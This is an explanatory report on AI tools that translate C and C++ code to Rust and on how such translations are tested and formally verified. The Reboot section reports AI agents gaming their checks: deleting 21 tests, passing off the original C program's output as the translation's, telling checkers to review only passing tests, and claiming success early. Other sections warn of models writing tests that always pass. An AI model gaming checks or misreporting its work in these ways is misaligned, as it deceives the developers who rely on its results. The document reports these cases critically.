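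ForCLift, a team from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and three other universities with a $5 million award, wants to prove that its translations are correct. Barrett-Wilt, in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, explains that the team's method, verified lifting, combines language models and program analysis with formal verification (computer-checked mathematical proof). The team is building mathematical models of what C and Rust programs mean, so that its tools can certify that a piece of Rust does what the original C did. It works one module at a time because verifying a large program in one step is too difficult. Alvin Cheung, one of the project's leaders, said at the time of the award that verified lifting had worked in several other areas but that translating C to Rust was still unsolved.

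MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams' tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of test material the laboratory uses. A battery is a collection of small programs that exercise particular features of C, and a milestone project is a much larger program that resembles real legacy software. By September 2026 the laboratory had released two batteries and three milestone projects. The teams see some of the programs six months before an evaluation, while others stay hidden.

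The laboratory judges translations on correctness, safety, performance and idiomatic style, roughly in that order of importance. To measure correctness, it runs the C and Rust programs on the same inputs and compares their printed output, return codes and any files they change. This doesn't prove that the programs always behave the same way, and Okhravi and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Safety is harder to measure. The laboratory counts the operations that need unsafe Rust, which is better than counting lines in blocks marked `unsafe`. But a library that C programs still call needs some unsafe code, and the count doesn't distinguish necessary uses from avoidable ones. In one case, a team's tool produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper for it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function.

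Reviewers judge style by scoring six aspects of the code, such as error handling and project structure, from one to five. They also use automatic warnings, but a translator can suppress these by inserting instructions to ignore them.

TRACTOR's results so far don't show which approach works best. In a 2026 keynote, Wallach presented a first round that used small, purpose-written programs, and said it was too early to declare anybody "winning" or "losing". According to *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on another translation tool, the published evaluation of 150 C programs combines the failure rates of all the teams, so readers can't tell which tool failed on which program. Okhravi and colleagues call fully automatic translation an aspiration and say that human judgement remains essential.

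### Intel's IDEAS, step by step

*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) presents detailed results from Intel, one of the TRACTOR teams. It describes a tool in which the language model only writes the Rust, while ordinary software controls what to translate next, what information to give the model and where to put its answer.

1. IDEAS splits the C project into functions, data structures and global variables, and translates each item after the ones it depends on. Items that depend on each other in a circle go to the model together.
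2. It assembles the context for the item. This includes Rust code from earlier steps, with full text for functions one call away and only signatures for the rest. (A signature gives a function's name, inputs and output.) It also includes C code that uses the item, because that code often reveals what a pointer is for. If there is too much of it, IDEAS gives priority to functions that involve void pointers.
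3. The model writes a Rust version. A line at the top of every file forbids unsafe code, so the compiler rejects any that the model produces. IDEAS tries again until the code compiles or it reaches a fixed number of attempts.
4. The remaining C code still has to call the new function, so IDEAS adds a C-compatible wrapper, which may contain unsafe code. A standard tool generates the wrapper's signature and the model fills in the body. IDEAS rejects the answer if the signature differs by even one byte.
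5. IDEAS puts the wrapper in place of the old C function and runs any available tests on the mixed program. If a test fails, it translates the item again from scratch. When no C is left, it can remove the wrappers and the unsafe code in them, but other C programs can then no longer use the result.

Data structures come early in this order, and a mistake in one can spoil everything that follows. Arvinte and Cornelius show how IDEAS handled a small C structure called `stbds_array_header`, which describes an array:

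| Field | Type in C | Type in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| `length` | `size_t` | `usize` |
| `capacity` | `size_t` | `usize` |
| `hash_table` | `void *` | `Option<Box<stbds_hash_index>>` |
| `temp` | `ptrdiff_t` | `isize` |

Three of the fields are numbers and easy to translate. The fourth, `hash_table`, is a void pointer, and the structure doesn't show what it points to. A separate search function converts the pointer to the type `stbds_hash_index`. IDEAS ranks functions with void pointers highest, so it included this function in the context, and GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right type in all ten attempts.

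The Rust type also records two facts that the C type does not. `Box` is a pointer that owns its data, so Rust frees the hash table along with the header. `Option` means the table may be absent, which C represents with a null pointer.

IDEAS has the model write functions that convert the C structure to the Rust type and back, with a test that the round trip loses nothing. This is meant to catch bad data structures before anything depends on them. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model can pass this check without converting the data correctly, for example by writing a test that always passes.

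They tried IDEAS on TRACTOR's second battery, which has 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines. These projects concentrate on features that make memory safety difficult, such as void pointers and manual freeing. Without test feedback, translations by GPT-5.4 passed every test on 63 projects and those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 73. When IDEAS could run tests during translation and retry after a failure, the numbers rose to 70 and 75. (Tests that another model had generated worked as well for this purpose as tests by experts.)

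The results without feedback are more informative, because a tool that retries until it passes a set of tests will do well on those tests. Sonnet's 73 out of 80 is impressive for a first attempt. But its translations passed 99% of the individual tests, so a project could easily be almost right and still contain an error. Some projects had only one test, which makes a perfect score easy to get.

### A trial on 112,000 lines

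libgit2 is a C library that implements Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to their code. Arvinte and Cornelius used IDEAS and Claude Opus 4.6 to translate its command-line tool, which came to about 112,000 lines of C. They deliberately left out the project's tests. They wanted to know whether a developer could cheaply repair a translation that only the compiler had checked.

IDEAS divided the code into about 4,600 items, including 133 that depended on one another in a circle, so it had to translate them together. No item failed to compile more than four times in a row. The result was about 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe blocks.

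The Rust translation of Git compiled, but much of it didn't work. `git help` ran correctly, while other commands, such as `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was that the code compared two addresses instead of the contents stored there, so the result was always "false". The model had also left several file operations as stubs, which are functions with the right signature that don't do the job. A compiler can't detect stubs because an unfinished function can be valid Rust. Parts of the code that stores Git's data were also missing.

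A developer working with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed these problems in four sessions totaling about eight person-hours. After that, libgit2's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` produced exactly the right output on Git's own source code.

Eight hours is far less than a manual rewrite of a program this size would take. But Arvinte and Cornelius confirmed identical behaviour for only one command on one repository. Crashes are also the easiest faults to repair, because the developer can see where they happen. A slightly wrong answer from a command that ran smoothly might well have escaped notice. Even so, the broken version had most of the security benefit of safe Rust, since its faults caused crashes and wrong answers without letting an attacker overwrite memory.

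### Interpreters and the value of unseen tests

Wang and colleagues built Reboot, a system that divides a program by feature instead of by function. They designed it for interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters are worth translating because they often process code from strangers, but they are hard to translate because a single feature, such as error handling, can involve many files.

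AI agents first simplify the C program. For the mujs interpreter, they removed features in 16 steps until it could only print fixed pieces of text. They then translated this tiny version into Rust and restored the features one step at a time, with a complete interpreter to test at every step. Other agents checked the work because the translating agents sometimes reported success before they had finished.

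Reboot translated six C interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into Rust with no unsafe code. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours, and a person had to intervene one to 11 times, for about five minutes each time. All six translated interpreters passed every test that Reboot had used during translation. They took 1.2 to 2.6 times as long as the C versions to run their test suites.

Wang and colleagues then ran new tests that the system had never had access to, and the pass rates fell to between 62% and 92%. For mujs, they also used the official JavaScript conformance tests. The Rust version passed 8,268 of the 9,853 tests that the C version passes, or 84%. Replacing the C version with the Rust version would probably break some existing scripts.

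Translation did improve security. Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, translated this weakened version and tried the original attacks on the result. None of the attacks corrupted memory. The researchers judged that the translation had eliminated 14 of the vulnerabilities and turned four into less serious failures, mostly crashes. The remaining two still let an attacker crash the interpreter by making it call itself until it runs out of stack space, which safe Rust doesn't prevent.

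Besides answering design questions, the people who intervened had to deal with agents undermining the tests. In one run, an agent told to update the tests deleted 21 of them. When Wang and colleagues tried to translate pocketpy in one go, without removing features first, an agent ran the original C program and presented its output as that of the translation. In a second attempt, the managing agent told the checkers to look only at tests that already passed. Translating in smaller steps made this behaviour rarer, but somebody still has to watch for it.

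### Specifications before code

Yao and colleagues built SpeC2Rust, a tool that has a language model write a specification before it writes any Rust. For each module, the model describes what the code must do, plans the Rust version and lists the tasks. The tool then generates code from these documents and repairs it until it compiles and passes the project's tests. Using GPT-5.4, it translated eight C projects of 418 to 49,757 lines into Rust that contained no unsafe code and passed every test. Without the specifications, seven of the eight projects still compiled, but the average test pass rate fell to 25%.

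An example from the SpeC2Rust paper shows why specifications help. The C version of `pwd`, which prints the name of the current directory, has a fallback for when the operating system can't supply the name, for instance because the path is too long. The fallback climbs from directory to directory and works out the name of each one. SpeC2Rust kept it, while SmartC2Rust, a competing tool, replaced all this with one call to Rust's standard library and still passed the tests.

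The same example makes SpeC2Rust's own perfect score less convincing. `pwd` had only two tests, and a translation that had lost an important part could pass both. The largest project, `cflow`, had 15 tests for nearly 50,000 lines. The line counts may also exaggerate the difficulty of the translations. The 25,790 lines of C for `pwd` became 2,134 lines of Rust, so most of the C was probably support code that the program hardly uses or that Rust's standard library replaces.

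RustPrint uses documentation in much the same way. In *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust*, Le-Anh, Le and colleagues (2026) tested it on eight C projects of 11,400 to 83,700 lines. With GPT-5.4, all eight translations compiled, 98.7% of the tests passed and 98.5% of the files contained no unsafe blocks. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also produced code that compiled for every project, but it preserved only about half of the features, compared with 98% for RustPrint. This measure favours RustPrint because an AI model judged the features by comparing documentation for the C and Rust versions, and RustPrint uses the same kind of comparison to correct its translations.

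### C++ is harder

TRACTOR covers only C, yet Chrome and many other large programs consist mostly of C++. C++ adds features that make a program do things with no visible instruction at that point in the code. When an object goes out of scope, for example, its destructor runs automatically and may close a connection or remove the object from a list kept elsewhere. With inheritance, the same call can run different functions depending on the object. Templates generate new code for each type they are used with. A translator that processes one function at a time can easily miss such behaviour.

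*Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lists what the Rust version of a program must preserve before designing that version. AI agents then write the code and revise it in response to checks for compilation, behaviour and unnecessary unsafe code. The test programs were seven C++ projects of about 5,000 to 15,000 lines and five modules of 10,000 to 27,000 lines from OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system. On average, the translations passed 91.9% of the tests for the projects and 87.9% for the modules. Translations by Claude Code, using the same underlying model, passed 69.5% and 45.4%.

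Part of this gap comes from incompatibility with the tests. Claude Code's translation of paho.mqtt.cpp, a messaging library, passed 3.3% of the tests because Claude Code had changed the form of functions that the tests call. Req2Rust's translation passed all of them. Changing these functions would be a serious fault in a library that other programs use, but the low score doesn't mean that 97% of the behaviour was wrong.

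The check on behaviour accounted for most of Req2Rust's success. Without it, all seven projects still compiled, but only 28.1% of the tests passed. In the messaging library, the Rust code produced without the check recorded that an operation had finished and woke any code waiting for it. But it didn't call the function that the program had registered to handle the operation's completion, or remove the finished entry from the client's list.

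Req2Rust left more unsafe code than Claude Code did, with an unsafe rate of 1.8% on the projects against 0.3%. The lower rate was not better in this case, because OpenHarmony's window manager has to call graphics services that are still in C++, and those calls need unsafe Rust. Claude Code's version mostly avoided these calls by keeping a record of the windows in its own memory, so it contained no unsafe code but could not replace the original.

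| System | Programs | Lines of source code | Tests passed | Unsafe code left | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAS | libgit2's command-line tool | 112,000 | Some commands crashed before repair | None | About 8 hours of repair |
| Reboot | 6 C interpreters | 6,000–23,000 | 100% of supplied tests, 62–92% of unseen ones | None | 1–11 interventions of about 5 minutes |
| SpeC2Rust | 8 C projects | 418–49,757 | 100% of supplied tests | None | Automatic |
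| RustPrint (GPT-5.4) | 8 C projects | 11,400–83,700 | 98.7% | In 1.5% of files | Automatic |
| Req2Rust | 7 C++ projects, 5 C++ modules | 5,000–27,000 | 91.9% and 87.9% | Rates of 1.8% and 1.1% | Automatic |

These pass rates are not comparable because the programs and tests differ. Reboot's figures for unseen tests are probably the best guide to how a translation would perform in real use, although they look worst in the table.

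### What small, well-tested programs can't show

Hassnain surveyed 34 translation tools that use language models and found 11 whose developers had released the original C and their Rust in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on newly generated inputs and compared the results. All 11 releases contained faulty translations, with 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong output or crashes on ordinary inputs. Of the faulty translations, 86 had passed the developers' own checks. For 81 of those, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that revealed the fault.

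One of the 11, ACTOR, had translated programs from DARPA's public test collection. Hassnain tested 149 of these translations and found defects in 36, including 26 that ACTOR had counted as correct. Fourteen of the 26 differed from the original C program only in how they read numbers. For example, C's standard functions accept a number with a space in front of it, but the usual Rust function rejects it. Small differences like this caused some of the trouble with Ubuntu's Rust utilities.

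Several of the 11 systems date from 2024 or 2025, so the number of defects is weak evidence of what the best current models would produce. Better models won't fix weak tests, though. Hassnain's own tests probably missed some defects too. When Hassnain planted errors, the tests caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system.

Tests on small programs also understate the difficulty of translating large ones. Le-Anh and colleagues point out that most programs in earlier benchmarks of whole-project translation had fewer than 1,000 lines. In a program that short, a model can consider all the code at once, and a bad choice of data structure is easy to correct. In libgit2, thousands of later translations may depend on that choice.

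Some test programs may also be too familiar to the models. Rust versions of `cat`, `pwd` and other standard utilities have been public for years, and a model may have learned from them in training. It would not have that help with a water company's control software, which has no public Rust version.

Most of the test programs read text or files and produce output that a computer can easily compare. Software that controls machinery also depends on timing and direct hardware access. Arvinte and Cornelius say that fully safe Rust is impossible for firmware that contains assembly code or calls low-level hardware libraries, and that some hardware platforms may not support the Rust compiler.

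The benchmarks also leave out many of the inputs that matter most for security. Attacks on C programs usually rely on undefined behaviour, which has no correct result to test a translation against. Lincoln Laboratory's automatic scoring currently skips inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour, and the tests for IDEAS covered only defined behaviour. Given such an input, a safe Rust translation might panic or continue with a wrong value. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change in behaviour the most dangerous outcome and say it is unclear how best to handle these cases.

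Old C code often lacks good tests, and in many cases the code itself is the only full description of what it should do. Wallach says TRACTOR must eventually convince a team to abandon its C code for the Rust version, and that producing evidence that the two versions are equivalent is harder than translating the code.

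## Tests and proofs that the new program behaves like the old one

Wallach points out that translating a program is easier than producing evidence that the translation is equivalent to the original, meaning that it behaves the same way on every input that matters. Where the C code is the only specification, somebody has to decide which parts of its behaviour the new program should keep.

### Which behaviour counts

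Wallach's three-line example program prints "Hello" and a name that the user types after the command. If the user forgets the name, the C program tries to print text from an invalid address and may crash. The automatic translation keeps this fault, while a hand-written Rust version prints the greeting with an empty name. The hand-written version is better, but a tool that compared it with the C program would report a difference.

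One way to define equivalence is to compare the programs only on inputs whose outcome the C standard defines. Let *C*(*x*) and *R*(*x*) be what the C and Rust programs visibly do with input *x*, and let *D* be the set of inputs that never trigger undefined behaviour in the C program. The translation is correct if

*R*(*x*) = *C*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*.

Outside *D*, the C standard allows any outcome, so the Rust program may do anything that is safe. That rule is right for buffer overflows, which nobody wants to keep, but it works less well for undefined behaviour that users depend on. For example, adding one to the largest C `int` is undefined, but in practice the result often wraps round to a large negative number, and some old code relies on this. By default, Rust panics in a debug build and wraps round in a release build, so the same translation may match the old program in one build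 but not the other.

Defined behaviour can be just as hard to translate. Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has a reference manual but no precise definition. In practice, the behaviour of CPython, the largely C program that runs almost all Python code, defines the language. If CPython handles a rare case oddly, some users' programs probably depend on the oddity. Correcting it in translation would break those programs, but keeping it may preserve a vulnerability.

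A language model can write the missing specification, but it may leave things out. In *Beyond Source Code*, Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues (2026) had models describe 300 short C programs in plain language and then translate from the description alone. The better model's translations passed 86% of the tests, compared with 98.6% for translation straight from the code. The researchers then had the model rebuild a C program from each description, and revised the description if the rebuilt program failed its tests. This raised the pass rate to 95.3%, though the same tests were used for both the checking and the final score. The programs were self-contained exercises from programming contests, and descriptions of a large program in which many functions share data would probably leave out more.

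### A wrong translation that passes its tests

The old program's test suite is the easiest source of evidence that the new program behaves the same way. It checks behavior the developers cared about, including whether bugs they fixed have come back. But Arvinte and Cornelius note that C has no standard testing framework, which makes it hard to run C tests on a Rust version.

Even a sensible-looking suite can miss a serious mistake. Suppose a program refuses to admit anyone on a list of blocked users. It compares names with this C function:

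```c
int same_name(const char *a, const char *b) {
    return strcmp(a, b) == 0;
}
```

`strcmp` compares two texts character by character and returns zero if they match. A translator produces this:

```rust
fn same_name(a: &str, b: &str) -> bool {
    std::ptr::eq(a, b)
}
```

The Rust function checks whether the two texts are in the same place in memory, instead of whether they contain the same characters. It compiles and has no unsafe code. The developers have three tests:

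| Test | Expected result | Likely result in Rust |
|---|---|---|
| `same_name("ann", "ann")` | true | true |
| `same_name("ann", "bob")` | false | false |
| `same_name("ann", "anna")` | false | false |

The first test can pass because the compiler often stores identical text in the source code only once, so both arguments have the same address. In real use, one name comes from a login form and the other from a file, so they have different addresses. The function then returns false even if both are "ann", and the blocked user gets in.

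The same kind of mistake made `git blame` crash in Intel's translation of libgit2, and the crash led the developer to it. But the program with the blocked users would keep running, so nobody would have a reason to look for the mistake.

### Generated tests

AI can write tests for programs that lack them. Arvinte and Cornelius tried this with Claude Mythos Preview on 68 C libraries from TRACTOR's second battery. They gave an agent one library at a time in an isolated environment and asked it to reach 100% branch coverage. It could call only the library's public functions and had to avoid undefined behaviour, which their tools would detect. The agent saw only the C code, so it could not fit its tests to a particular translation.

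Branch coverage is the percentage of a program's branches that its tests run. An `if` statement has two branches, one for when its condition is true and one for when it is false. The agent achieved a mean coverage of 88.28% and a median of 91.18%. The mean cost per project was $13.20 and the median was $4.20, and the whole trial cost about $900. The agent typically wrote only two batches of tests before stopping. In the two libraries with the lowest coverage, the researchers confirmed by hand that calls to public functions could not reach the untested branches.

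At that price, a lack of tests is no longer a good reason to translate a small library without checking that the new code behaves like the old. But none of these projects had more than 3,500 lines, and Arvinte and Cornelius say that a project with millions of lines would require a reliable way to divide up the work.

High coverage also doesn't show that a translation is right. `same_name` contains no branches, so its three tests cover it completely. Or suppose a C program refuses requests for more than 100 items (`n > 100`) and the Rust version refuses requests for 100 or more (`n >= 100`). Tests with 5 and 500 exercise both outcomes in both programs, and the results agree. Only a test with exactly 100 would reveal the difference.

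Some tests can't fail. A test that calls a function and ignores the result adds as much coverage as one that checks it. A model that has to produce passing tests might compare the Rust output with itself, or catch every error and report success. Taking the expected results from the C program makes such tests harder to write. Developers can also deliberately add errors to the Rust code and count how many the tests catch, as Hassnain did.

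Most hand-written tests pair one input with one expected answer, while a property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs. Anthropic built an agent that infers such rules from code and used it to find bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most popular Python packages. For a translation, the obvious rule is that the old and new programs should agree.

### Differential fuzzing

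A fuzzer usually generates inputs by randomly changing earlier ones and keeping those that reach new parts of the program. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, while differential fuzzing runs both programs on each input and compares the results. The C program's results serve as the expected answers, so nobody has to write them down. A differential fuzzer would expose the mistake in `same_name` as soon as it put two equal names at different addresses.

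If the two programs differ on a share *p* of random inputs, the chance that *n* independent inputs reveal no difference is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after 10 million random inputs without a difference, a tester can be 95% confident that the programs differ on fewer than about three inputs in 10 million.

Agreement on random inputs is good evidence that the two programs will behave alike in everyday use, as long as those inputs resemble everyday ones. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because attackers choose their inputs deliberately. If the programs differ only when a four-byte field holds one particular value, a random value will reveal the difference about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Good fuzzers do better by tracking which comparisons the program makes, but they can still miss faults that appear only when several unlikely conditions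 occur at once.

Differential fuzzing also produces false alarms. Two correct programs may print different times or list the same items in a different order. If an input triggers undefined behaviour, the C program may produce different output from one run to the next. Developers therefore filter out such differences, but an overly broad filter will hide real faults.

Comparing the two programs is harder when their inputs are more complicated than text or numbers. *Validated Code Translation for Projects with External Libraries* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in translations from the Go language to Rust. An encryption library may hide the contents of a key from the programs that use it, and the Go and Rust libraries may store the same key differently, so a tester can't simply copy the key from one program to the other. The paper's tool has a model write converters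 that use only the libraries' public functions and pass the key through a shared format. The tool checks that a value is unchanged after conversion to Rust and back, and only then runs both versions of a function on the same inputs.

On six Go projects, an average of 95.83% of the translations compiled and matched the original on inputs from the projects' unit tests. The comparison was only as varied as those tests. C would be harder to translate, since Go already prevents most memory errors and records the length of its lists.

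*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAIL, a system that searches for differences more deliberately. It collects lessons from failed translations, such as how to turn a C pointer and its buffer into a Rust slice. A Challenger agent then tries to show that a lesson is incomplete.

1. The Challenger writes a small C program that tests the limits of the lesson, along with checks on what the Rust version must do. For example, the program may depend on whether a text's length includes the zero byte at its end.
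2. The Translator translates this program using the lesson.
3. If the result fails to compile or fails a check, a Refiner revises the lesson.
4. The Translator tries again, and TRAIL keeps the revision only if the new attempt succeeds.

The Challenger also tests lessons in combination, because two sound lessons can conflict. For example, one might keep the zero byte while another builds a slice without it. On 100 projects, TRAIL's translations compiled 23.1% more often and behaved correctly 15.9% more often than those of the best rival system. These are relative gains, so if the rival's translations behaved correctly 50% of the time, TRAIL's would do so about 58% of the time. The lessons also helped on 20 projects from another collection. But the Challenger tests the lessons, not the finished translations, and the final scores still depend on the projects' tests.

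### What a proof adds

Tests sample a program's inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, a person or an AI system states a property of a program in mathematical terms and writes a proof of it, and a proof checker confirms every step. Consider a C loop that fills a buffer of *n* bytes with zeros:

`for (i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = 0;`

A short proof shows that the loop never writes outside the buffer. The variable `i` starts at zero and only increases, so it is never negative, and the program writes only while `i` is less than *n*. Every write therefore falls between position 0 and position *n* − 1, whatever *n* is. If the programmer had typed `i <= n`, the proof would fail, because the loop would also write to position *n*, one past the end.

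Real programs need much longer proofs. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls access to the hardware). Its developers proved in 2009 that its C code does what a precise specification requires. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that this took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Few owners of ordinary software could afford that much work. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), so each line of code needed about 23 lines of proof.

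In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to change this, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again any number of times. Less than a year later, Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem used this method for 123 open-source libraries.

### The proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which Claude wrote proofs about fuzz tests for software libraries. A fuzz test is a small program that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to some of a library's functions. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, and each already had at least one fuzz test. Claude wrote the proofs in the Rocq language, and Rocq's checker verified them. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of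 Proofs*, 2026).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each of 239 compiled test programs exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that the programmer has declared must hold. No fuzzer could establish this by trying every input, since there are 256<sup>1,000</sup> possible inputs of just 1,000 bytes.

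The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers only code that the test programs can reach. A function that no test program calls could still contain a buffer overflow.
- The proofs assume a program with a single thread, meaning that it does one thing at a time, and with all its library code built in.
- They rely on a model of how Linux behaves and on a fixed amount of memory.
- They apply to machine code for RISC-V processors. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, for which a compiler produces different machine code from the same C.

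Some of the proofs also apply to repaired code. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. People still running the old version have the bug, and no proof covers their code. Claude did not find proofs for some other test programs.

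| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 239 test programs and the library code they reach |
| Property | The kernel does what its specification requires | The test program exits normally on any input under 64 MB |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Time | About 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The drop in effort is very large. Even if all 15 authors had worked full time for a month, that would be little more than one person-year. But the seL4 proof establishes much more about each line of code, because a no-crash proof doesn't rule out wrong answers. For example, a library can accept a forged signature and still exit normally.

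### From safety to equivalence

A proof that the Rust version never crashes would also not show that it behaves like the original. A program that does nothing never crashes, so a version made entirely of stubs could be proved crash-free. To prove that the two programs are equivalent, somebody has to define exactly what both should do.

Theorem's *lf-lean* shows that AI can produce such proofs for precisely defined languages. It covers translation from Rocq to Lean, which are both proof languages. A tool reads the Rocq source code and derives the theorem that a correct Lean translation must satisfy. AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook and proved the translations correct. This was much easier than working with C and Rust would be, because Rocq and Lean have precise mathematical meanings and no undefined behaviour.

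A written standard can serve the same purpose. Anthropic's project included a proof that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental encryption library written by language models. Its developers have proofs that its low-level code matches a mathematical description of each algorithm on six processor families, and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data. The timing proof matters because a translation could give the right outputs and still vary slightly in running time, which an attacker might be able to use to infer a key.

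Most old software has no such standard, so developers have to build a mathematical model of the code and show that the model is accurate. Andrews and Zhang had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before having agents prove anything about it. By November 2026, 4,071 functions, or 16% of CPython, had passed a review by a second agent. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the proofs are about the Lean copies, and the evidence that those copies match the C code comes from testing.

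Developers can close that gap with another proof. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a blockchain project that first proved properties of a model of its balance checks, and later proved that the C++ function matched the model. Anthropic combined proof and testing for a Rust interpreter for part of the Python language. Claude proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour, and the researchers compared it with CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs. Roughly 850 behaved differently, all because of known edge cases, and an owner would still have to decide whether any of those cases mattered.

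As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right property to prove matters more. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that writing the specification and the model is now the main difficulty. They work for a company that sells verification, but their point is sound. A proof checker will reject a bad proof, but it can't detect that a specification omits something important. Logic bugs are especially likely to be missed because, as Anthropic notes in its work on finding them, they break rules that are usually implicit.

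Code outside the proof can fail too. *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Over 105 million runs, the proved code had no memory errors, according to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). The tester still found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover, including one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need.

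### Could proofs replace rewriting?

If AI can prove that existing C code is free of memory errors, the code's owner may not need to rewrite it in Rust. The program's behaviour stays the same, apart from fixes to any bugs the proof exposes, so the owner doesn't have to show that a new program matches the old one. A proof that the program can't crash also gives a guarantee that safe Rust doesn't, because safe Rust programs can still panic.

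Leip (2026) stresses another advantage of proofs about machine code in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. Unlike safe Rust, they don't rely on a bug-free compiler. Leip's team has published a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but far more widely used.

Proofs can also cover attacks that Rust doesn't address. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the encryption library behind the messaging app Signal, without changing the library's code. One property is that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Checking those 26,000 lines is a lot of work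 but feasible.

Scale is the main obstacle. In Anthropic's project, a binary of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, and a browser or a large control system is far bigger. Many such programs are also concurrent, meaning they do several things at once. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that researchers lack good frameworks even for stating what concurrent programs should do, and that the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified.

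Proofs also need maintenance. A proof about machine code applies only to that exact code, so changing a function or even the compiler version may require a new proof. Rust's compiler repeats its checks on every build. Proofs therefore suit small, stable components that handle untrusted input, such as a library that decodes images or compressed files, especially if they already have good fuzz tests. Rust is better for code that changes every week.

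Owners can also prepare for a rewrite by proving that the C library has no memory errors on any input up to a certain size. They then don't have to decide what the Rust version should do in place of an overflow on those inputs, and a differential fuzzer can compare the two programs on them without memory corruption in the old one distorting the results.

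## Rewrites of software in real use

AI agents can now rewrite a widely used program in days or weeks, but the new version protects people only if they install it and someone maintains it. The rewrites of 2026 differ widely in both respects.

### Google's replacement of giflib

Google used differential testing to replace giflib, a C library that reads and writes GIF images. According to Google's *Scaling Memory Safety*, the goal was to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities. giflib is an obvious target for attackers because it decodes untrusted files. It has only about 3,000 lines of code, and its output is easy to check because two correct decoders should produce the same picture from the same file.

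According to 何 (2026) in *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, two Google engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, asked the company's Gemini model to rewrite the C code in Rust. They kept the library's symbols, the names other compiled programs use to find its functions, so existing C programs could call the new library as before.

Humans had to correct Gemini's first version. It had trouble with which code owns the data behind a pointer and how long that data must stay in memory, particularly at the foreign function interface, where C programs still pass raw pointers. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) also concludes that AI translations need continuing human oversight.

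The engineers then had Gemini repair the code in rounds while they compared the two versions. They decoded more than 30 million real GIF files to check that the images matched bit for bit. They also fuzzed the library for six days with 200 million inputs to cover unusual files.

The fuzzing exposed two problems, both in the original C. The code mishandled a rare case when decompressing image data. An earlier patch had also introduced a write outside a block of memory, so repairing C by hand can evidently add memory-safety bugs.

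Outside researchers reported the second flaw too. *CVE-2026-26740* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the flaw's publication date as March 18, 2026 and its severity as 8.2 out of 10. Google's production systems already ran the Rust version, so the flaw didn't affect them. It might not have done Google much harm anyway, because the faulty function is in the code for writing GIFs and the catalogue mentions only denial of service. But the Rust version would have blocked the bad write even if nobody had found the flaw.

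何 reports that the Rust library is about as fast as the C one. Google also stopped decoding images in sandboxes, which shortened the longest delays. Removing the sandboxes gives up some of the added security, because unsafe code at the boundary with C may still contain mistakes. The risk is probably small for 3,000 lines that Google tested this heavily. Keeping the sandbox would be wiser for a larger library with weaker tests.

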